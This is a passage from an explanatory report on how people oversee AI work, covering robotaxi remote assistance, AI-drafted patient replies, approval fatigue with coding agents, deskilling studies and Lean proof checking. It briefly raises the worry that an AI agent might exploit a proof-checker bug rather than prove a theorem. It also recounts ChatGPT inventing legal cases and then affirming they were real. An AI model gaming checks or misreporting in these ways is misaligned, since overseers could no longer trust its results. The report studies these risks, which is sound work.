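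A limit per person also doesn't cap the total number of submissions. If 20,000 people each submitted two papers in a month, moderators would still have 40,000 to screen. Most researchers write far fewer than two papers a month, so the limit would restrain only the heaviest submitters. If AI mainly helped many people write one more paper a year, the limit would barely reduce moderators' work.

Submission counts alone would not show whether such a limit helped. arXiv would also need to track how long papers wait, to see whether moderators are falling behind, and have a second moderator recheck a random sample of accepted papers, to see whether moderators are looking less closely.

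## Staffed services and incident investigations

The software company that He and colleagues studied ran short of reviewers only after its output had grown. Other services expect from the start that they will need people, and pay them to stand by for cases the AI can't handle.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

When a driverless taxi can't interpret something, such as an unusual road closure, it can request help from a remote assistant, who looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. In early 2026, seven companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), described this work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. At nearly all of them, assistants only advise, and the vehicle's software determines whether to follow the advice. According to Tesla's letter, however, its assistants can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

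Assistants' tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to finding a way round an obstacle. At Waymo, which had the largest service of the seven, a senior team also deals with collisions. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, describes a collision in which a Waymo taxi hit a student in Santa Monica. The car braked by itself, and a remote assistant then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Assistants usually take several seconds to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision.

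Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per assistant, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

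Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars in 2023, according to Gizmodo. Each car was in contact with an assistant for 2–4% of its time on the road. On those figures, an assistant would have been busy between 30% (15 cars at 2%) and 80% (20 cars at 4%) of the time.

Waymo's assistants therefore seem to cover more than twice as many cars as Cruise's did. But the companies used different technology and may have counted cars differently, so this is weak evidence of a trend. Waymo says in its letter that requests per mile have fallen, but it keeps the rate confidential. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene.

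A small staff could be handling either a few requests for help or many short ones, so its size doesn't show how often the cars need help. Cruise's cars typically had a session every four or five miles. At that rate, Waymo's four million miles a week would have produced 800,000 to a million sessions, and its assistants would have had 42 to 53 seconds for each. That is feasible, because Waymo's exchanges typically last only seconds. Waymo also says its cars resolve most requests themselves before an assistant replies, so the number of requests would overstate how much help they need.

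Motional's letter instead reports the share of its remote interactions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles. This fell from about 90% in 2022 to only about 6% by 2026, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and steering round things. The figures show that Motional fixed one weakness, but not how much human help the cars still need. Total interactions would have fallen by almost nine-tenths if requests of other kinds had stayed constant, but would not have fallen at all if those requests had become about nine times as common.

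Waymo's staffing may also have changed since February. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, close to the figure for Waymo's whole service in February.

### When every car asks at once

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars asked for human help at once. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark junctions, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended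 the service just before 6 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area and drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. That count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it doesn't measure the effect of the queue. Emergency workers had to move two cars by hand.

According to Waymo, its cars recognised the dead traffic signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. People were therefore mostly confirming correct judgments, and for an hour their attention was the limiting factor.

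Hiring enough assistants for the busiest hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo instead added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out. The mark gives hundreds of cars the same context at once, so fewer of them need to send requests. According to Zoox's letter, the company tracks how busy its assistants are and makes fewer taxis available when the assistants have too much to do.

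More staff would not have prevented an error in Austin, Texas, three weeks later. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo taxi that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

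The car had behaved correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. The companies had assured Markey that their cars reject unsafe advice, and his office argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but it has less basis for rejecting an answer it requested because its software was uncertain.

The senator's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the assistant was in Michigan, not at one of the company's centres in the Philippines, and the median delay from Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

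### Review that loosens in stages

A pilot in Utah reduces human review on a schedule. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the state allows an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

| Patients | What a physician does | What happens to an error the physician spots |
|---|---|---|
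| First 100 | Approves every prescription | It never reaches the patient |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | The patient may already have started treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | The physician can correct it only if it is in the sample |

Checking a sample of prescriptions instead of approving every one would save reviewers a lot of time if the service grew. If 1,000 patients used it each week and each review took three minutes, approving every prescription would take 50 hours a week, while checking 50 of them would take two and a half.

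However, the record at each stage supports only limited confidence. By the earlier calculation for clean audits, 100 flawless prescriptions are compatible with an error rate of about 3%, and 500 with about 0.6%. The weekly sample could also miss a decline in quality for some time. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain no errors in six weeks out of ten.

The short list of treatments matters as much as the review because it limits the harm a wrong choice can do. Under Lijo's rule, less checking is worthwhile when each error does less harm. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug with a narrow margin between a helpful and a dangerous dose. Physicians also can't spot what the records leave out, so if a patient forgets to mention an allergy, a reviewer who reads the same answers as the AI will probably approve the same prescription.

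### Drafted replies in live use

Several US health systems have connected language models to the inboxes where clinicians answer patients' messages. The model drafts a reply, which the clinician can edit or ignore. Unlike Utah's reviewers, clinicians can answer the messages themselves.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises live studies in which staff left most drafts unused. They used 12% of about 21,000 drafts in one study and 20% of about 9,600 in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at a later follow-up, after nurses had joined the physicians, but staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

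Of the two studies that measured time, one found no change in how long 162 clinicians spent reading or writing. The other introduced the tool to groups of physicians at different times. Physicians with drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying, and they wrote longer replies.

Time savings are hard to achieve partly because clinicians spend time reading drafts they don't use. If they read every draft but use only one in five, each draft they use has to save five times as long as a draft takes to read, just to make up for the reading. At 12% use, it has to save more than eight times as long, and at 36%, nearly three times. A tool that produced drafts only for messages it handled well could save time even if it wrote far fewer drafts.

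Clinicians in the study of 162 reported a lower workload and less exhaustion, even though the measured times had not changed. Editing may feel easier than starting with a blank page. The study compared the same clinic before and after it started using the tool, so enthusiasm for something new may also have contributed.

Missing context is one reason AI drafts need so much work. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing Burden* (2026) describes how Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she still felt sick. The AI suggested changes to her diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Training models on a mixture of physicians' and AI replies cut the estimated amount of editing by 26%, but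 the researchers have not yet measured how long editing takes.

Giving the model more of the record also helps. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that drafts improved when the model received the doctor's latest assessment and plan. These notes supply some of the context that clinicians otherwise have to add themselves.

Low use also limits how many errors reach patients, because patients never see the drafts that clinicians don't use. But the planted-error study of patient messages suggests that editing is poor protection against errors in the drafts clinicians do use. If better drafts lead clinicians to use more of them, more of the remaining errors will reach patients unless clinicians catch them.

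### Permission requests and approval fatigue

AI agents request permission much more often than drafts appear in a clinic's inbox. A programming agent may pause for approval before editing a file, running a command or contacting a website. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of such requests.

Many users stop approving an agent's actions one by one. In its analysis *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to watching and intervening when needed. This saves time but works only if they notice a problem before the agent does any damage.

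An approval rate of 93% doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if that many were sensible. To measure attention, a developer would have to insert some harmless but clearly wrong requests and count how many of them users refused.

Even so, there are good reasons to expect approval fatigue, the habit of approving actions without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues explain that routine decisions encourage fast, habitual thinking, and that people do not easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as relying on an agent's plan to predict what it will do.

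Some of this clicking is rational. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a person needs ten seconds of careful reading to recognise it. By Lijo's rule, reading every request is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful one saves more than 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. A request to run a test rarely carries such a risk, but a request to delete a customer database does. If both appear in the same small box with the same button, people will apply the habit they form on test requests to deletion requests.

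This is a reason to ask for approval less often. A developer can confine the agent to a copy of the files, where mistakes are easy to undo, and have it ask only before irreversible actions. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train later models on people's responses, so careless approvals may reinforce the behaviour that was approved.

### A death during a road test

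A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The operator had to notice a hazard within seconds, after long uneventful periods.

According to the NTSB's final report (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. The operator heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted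 emergency braking while its own system was driving.

The operator had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about complacency. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and managers rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operators.

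This was the kind of monitoring job Bainbridge had warned about. Remote assistants for driverless taxis don't have to keep watch, because the car calls them. This means they can't help with a hazard the car doesn't recognise.

### Invented citations and a consultant's report

Lawyers have much more time to catch an error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited six court decisions that didn't exist. Both the lawyer and the colleague who signed the brief should have caught this, but neither looked the cases up in a reliable legal database. The colleague relied on the first lawyer's work.

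The first lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. This second check was prone to missing the same kinds of errors as the first. The airline's lawyers then reported that they couldn't find the cases. The judge couldn't find them either, and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings.

The invented cases had plausible names, courts and dates, so anyone who only read the brief had little sign that they were false. Checking them was easy, because anyone can look up the record of a real decision. The lawyers missed the error because neither of them looked up the cases, although they had time.

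Deloitte's Australian firm made a similar mistake in a report on the country's welfare compliance system, for which the government paid about A$440,000. The version published in July 2025 cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's reviewers had the first chance to catch these errors, and the government department that received the report had the next. Public accounts don't show how long either spent checking the references.

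Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. One reference credited a law professor with a book that Rudge had never heard of and that lay outside her field. Recognizing the error took knowledge of who works on the subject, which most reviewers of a long report would lack. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and repaid part of the fee. The department said the recommendations still stood.

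The operator in Tempe had only seconds to act, and the alarm came too late. The lawyers' and consultants' errors still got through even though they had days or weeks to check their work. More time helps only if someone uses it for the right check, such as opening every source in a reference list. In both documents, an outsider with a reason to look closely found errors that the people responsible had missed.

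### The catches that nobody records

Investigations are good at showing how an error got through, because they can reconstruct who was on duty, what was on the screen and how many seconds were left. But they can't show how often people catch errors, because a caught error rarely becomes an incident. If a lawyer looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it, the court's records won't show it.

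Suppose ten errors get past reviewers in a year. If reviewers catch half of all errors, they stopped ten others, and if they catch 99.9%, they stopped 9,990, but the ten incident reports would look the same in either case. The records also omit errors that nobody notices, so they undercount the errors that escape.

Errors also look more obvious after an incident than they were at the time. Investigators already know which reference was false or which second mattered, but the reviewer had to find it among many that were fine.

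Driverless taxi companies could provide the missing numbers, because they log every exchange between a car and an assistant. Motional reports that its assistants have not contributed to any crash or near miss, but outsiders can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many requests the assistants answered. Waymo already audits samples of its assistants' answers. If it published the share that were wrong, the public could judge whether errors like the one involving the school bus are rare.

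### When the law requires a person

Some work requires a person to take part whether or not the AI needs help. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

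These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do, with little attention to whether people can realistically do it at each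 decision.

Liability can have the same effect as a legal requirement. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its citations, whatever software produced them. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but they did not charge Uber. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame when a system they had little control over fails.

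A required human step takes just as much time after the AI improves. It can still be worthwhile, since it gives clients someone to complain to and may prevent a rare disaster. But if a law made the account manager at the advertising agency check every report, the manager would spend hours on nearly perfect reports when other work might need that time more.

Regulators can avoid this by tying the amount of review to the system's record, as Utah has partly done. Utah's schedule reduces review after a set number of patients. A stricter version would also require a low measured error rate before each reduction and restore full review if the rate rose.

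## What overseers report, and whether their skill lasts

A law or an employer can require someone to oversee an AI system, but that person largely decides what that involves. Logs and incident reports show little of this, so researchers have asked overseers directly. Other researchers have tested whether people who work with AI keep the skills needed to oversee it.

### How developers oversee their agents

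*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on hour-long interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents at work, most of them daily. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do.

The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and wrote instructions about the project. One developer kept improving a file of these instructions and called it "the most important asset". Others kept the default settings.

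They also drafted and corrected a plan with the agent, and divided the job into pieces small enough to test separately. When the agent kept misinterpreting the request, one developer wrote the crucial lines by hand and let the agent do the rest.

Developers rarely monitored agents live, because the tasks they gave them on production software were usually small and took a minute or less. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, and preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

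The developers talked most about reviewing the work afterwards. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. Each correction also meant another full review, because the agent might have changed something else too.

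People at AI companies describe the same loss of familiarity. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says that on days when everything breaks, they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### The work that queue data miss

People supply much of the context memory and client judgment before the agent starts. Developers told agents which of several workable approaches was right for the project and what the company's coding practices were. They also had to specify things a colleague would have assumed, such as the programming language.

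One developer illustrated the need for client judgment with a request for software that plans a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may build exactly that, but a good developer realises that the software needs a setting for how long the break lasts. Another developer would happily stop reading the agent's code if people could guarantee that the tests captured what the product manager or designer wanted. People would then work on finding out what the manager or designer wanted and checking the tests.

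Review records miss this work because they only cover the time after someone opens the pull request. Suppose a developer spends 40 minutes planning a change, and this cuts the review from 30 minutes to 10. The records would show that review had become three times as fast, although the total human time had risen from 30 minutes to 50. Lijo's formula for the speed-up avoids this mistake by counting the time spent specifying a task. The interviews can't show how long specifying a task usually takes, or whether it saves at least that much time by reducing repairs.

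### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing an agent's work:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

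In the planted-error experiment with programmers, the silent defects all passed the required checks, which shows the weakness of relying on tests. If the agent also writes the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is riskier still. One developer released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said they "looked legit". His review was close to the checking role that Bainbridge called impossible. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, but different AI systems can make the same mistake.

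The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair for a prototype, where a missed defect does little harm. But the developers couldn't know how many defects they had missed by taking shortcuts, and the study did not measure this.

The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist but weak evidence of how common they are, because the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and chose heavy users, mostly at well-resourced companies. The interviewers also asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, so the division into four kinds of oversight partly reflects their questions.

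### What people say about checking

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is based on an October 2025 online survey of 1,149 people around the world who write code or manage developers and had used AI at work in the past year. In its most quoted results, 96% of developers said they don't fully trust AI-generated code, and only 48% said they always check it before committing it.

Both figures separate people who "completely" agreed with a statement from everyone else. 4% completely agreed that they trusted AI code to be functionally correct, so the 96% includes people who agreed somewhat. The 48% completely agreed that they always check AI code before committing it, and another 27% agreed somewhat.

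Therefore, at least 48% of respondents didn't fully trust AI code and didn't fully claim that they always check it. Many of them may trust it moderately and check most of it, which can be a sensible use of time. The statement didn't define a check, so a developer who runs the tests and one who reads every line could both say that they always check.

Of the respondents, 38% thought reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, and 27% thought it took less. Among those with ten years' experience or less, 40% found it harder, compared with 29% of those with at least 20 years. This fits the idea that checking is harder for less skilled people, but experienced developers may also use AI for different tasks or check its code less closely.

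Sonar's report ends by promoting its own product, SonarQube, which checks code automatically. According to the report, developers who didn't use SonarQube were 80% more likely to say that AI had made outages more frequent. About 7% of non-users said this, compared with about 4% of users, and companies that buy such a tool may be more careful in other ways too.

### Strain from supervising AI

Supervising AI can also be tiring. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside questioned 1,488 full-time US workers. According to Search Engine Journal, the respondents worked at large companies and answered in January 2026.

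The researchers defined "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it. ITPro reports rates of 26% in marketing, the account manager's field, 18% in software engineering, and about 9% among managers and leaders.

Workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Fortune, 2026).

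These are associations in a single survey. Demanding jobs may involve both more oversight and more fatigue, even if the oversight doesn't cause the fatigue. Asking whether someone has ever felt this way also doesn't distinguish one bad afternoon from months of exhaustion. Some respondents said they made more small mistakes, but a survey can't measure how many they made or show whether tired people miss more of the AI's mistakes.

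If overseeing AI exhausts people, an account manager can do it attentively for only part of the working day. The effect may depend on which tasks the AI takes over, since clinicians who were given AI drafts of their replies to patients reported less exhaustion.

### Learning a skill with AI

A night's rest can help a tired reviewer, but not one who never learned the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI gets in the way of learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio.

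Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, a slightly wider gap. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster.

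The effect was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is close to what a reviewer of AI code has to do. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them something. But the researchers had not planned this comparison.

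They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
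| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or fix problems | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Using AI to understand the work may therefore do little harm to learning. But people chose their own approach, and those who asked good questions may already have been better or keener learners.

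The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the results can't show how long the gap lasts. Participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible. An employee who expected to use the library again next month would have more reason to learn it. But today's coding agents need fewer questions from the user than a chat assistant did, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further.

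### Does the gap last?

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested students immediately after a programming session and again later. In the first test, 85% of the 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the 29 who had used it. In the later test, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The students who had worked without AI also did better overall on both tests.

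Those students had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks (11.4 minutes, compared with 5.9), which may explain much of the difference. Remembering a line of code is also a different skill from finding an error in it.

An older experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no loss of skill. A week after training, beginners who had used a code generator did at least as well without it as beginners who had never had it. The generator group had also modified code by hand after each training task in which they could generate it. This practice may have protected their learning, but the experiment did not test that.

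In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looked for similar differences over a longer period, following 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao inferred AI use from signs such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. The results fit the idea that people who use AI to support their practice pass evaluations without it, while those who use it instead of practising fail. But Yao could not observe who used AI, and programmers who had improved without it would show some of the same signs.

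### Losing a skill one already has

Experienced people might also lose skills they no longer use. Sánchez found only one study that tested this directly in medicine, an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI detection software for colonoscopies. The study looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction.

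The share of these examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

A loss of skill would explain this, but so would a change in the kinds of patients the doctors examined without the software once it was available. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time, which a before-and-after comparison can't rule out.

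A newer study did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
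|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment, neither group's performance differed significantly between the first and last periods, so the study found no loss of skill and no lasting gain.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, which makes their results uncertain. Loss of skill among experts remains plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

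### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues predict a slower and larger loss, which they call the "missing junior loop". They argue that people build expertise by doing routine work, so automating beginners' work now will leave fewer people able to verify AI output later. At the advertising agency, the next account manager would never have compiled reports as a junior, so they would need another way to learn the work.

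The experiments with programmers support one part of this argument, that people can learn less about a task when AI does it for them. But this effect depends on how they use the AI, and the evidence covers only hours or weeks rather than whole careers.

There is little evidence that people who train with AI become worse professionals, and some evidence that they don't. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI performed better than those who had not. The study was retrospective, and six doctors are far too few to settle the matter.

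Colonoscopy is also a favourable case because the trainee still does the whole examination and can learn when the software points out growths they may have overlooked. An agent that writes a finished report gives a junior no such practice unless someone asks the junior to work through it.

The rest of the argument is conjecture, because none of these studies measured whether employers hire fewer beginners or give them less work, or whether the supply of competent reviewers has shrunk. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect AI to offer simulated practice that helps people master a field faster. In Sonar's survey, 62% of developers with ten years' experience or less said AI gave them more time to improve their skills, but half were very or extremely concerned about losing their coding abilities.

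An employer could test the argument by randomly assigning some new recruits to compile a share of the reports by hand. After a year, all the recruits could review reports with planted errors, without AI help. The results would show whether routine work builds the skill of checking, and how much routine work people need.

Employment figures would take much longer to show a problem. Suppose reviewers train for five years and then work for 30, and a profession halves its intake of beginners today. The number of reviewers would stay the same for five years, then fall each year by about 1.7% of its original level. Ten years after the cut, it would be only about 8% lower, and extra beginners hired in response would need five years of training.

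## Tests of machines as checkers

If people with the skill to check AI work become scarce, machines will have to do more of the checking. That frees human attention only if people can rely on a machine's result without repeating the work. Mathematics comes closest to this.

### What a proof checker establishes

A formal proof includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it, whereas an ordinary mathematical proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks every proof, so an argument can't pass just because it sounds convincing.

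People used to write formal proofs by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to produce 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct without anyone having to read it.

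The certification rests on four findings:

- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent programs compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it.

The first required human judgment, and programs checked the last three. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads, and that another took 28 minutes.

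Checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has never seen an agent try this unprompted. Using several checkers written by different people makes it less likely that they all share a flaw. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, created by Breitner, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

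### Proving the right statement

A proof checker can't check whether a statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The faulty version also allows zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it. A faulty statement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because a proof of it would pass every check.

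Confirming the statement was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib's version takes one line and uses definitions that people had already examined. It is much harder when the library lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

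Readers can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, and 290 of them came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might assume so.

The advertising agency would have the same problem with a program that checks the sales total in each report. The program could prove that the total matches the orders in the shop's records, but somebody would still have to specify that the client wants wholesale orders left out.

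### Errors planted in scientific papers

Most work has no formal rules that settle whether it is correct, so the machine checker is usually another language model. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others, then ran the papers through two commercial review tools and AI models from three companies.

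The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the higher total came from combining different systems.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had deleted the pre-registration details from one paper, along with the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors reported only the results that suited them, so a careful reviewer would ask about the missing information.

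The models cost only a few cents per error caught, but a person has to read their comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. At two minutes per comment, reading them would take about an hour and 40 minutes for each one. All 11 systems together would produce more than 3,600 comments, although many would overlap. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it's unclear how many of the comments that matched no planted error identified real problems in the original papers.

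A second benchmark did measure false alarms. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They tested 12 AI reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical. The table shows the share of errors that three of the best reviewers found in the astrophysics papers:

| Type of error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | Skepthical |
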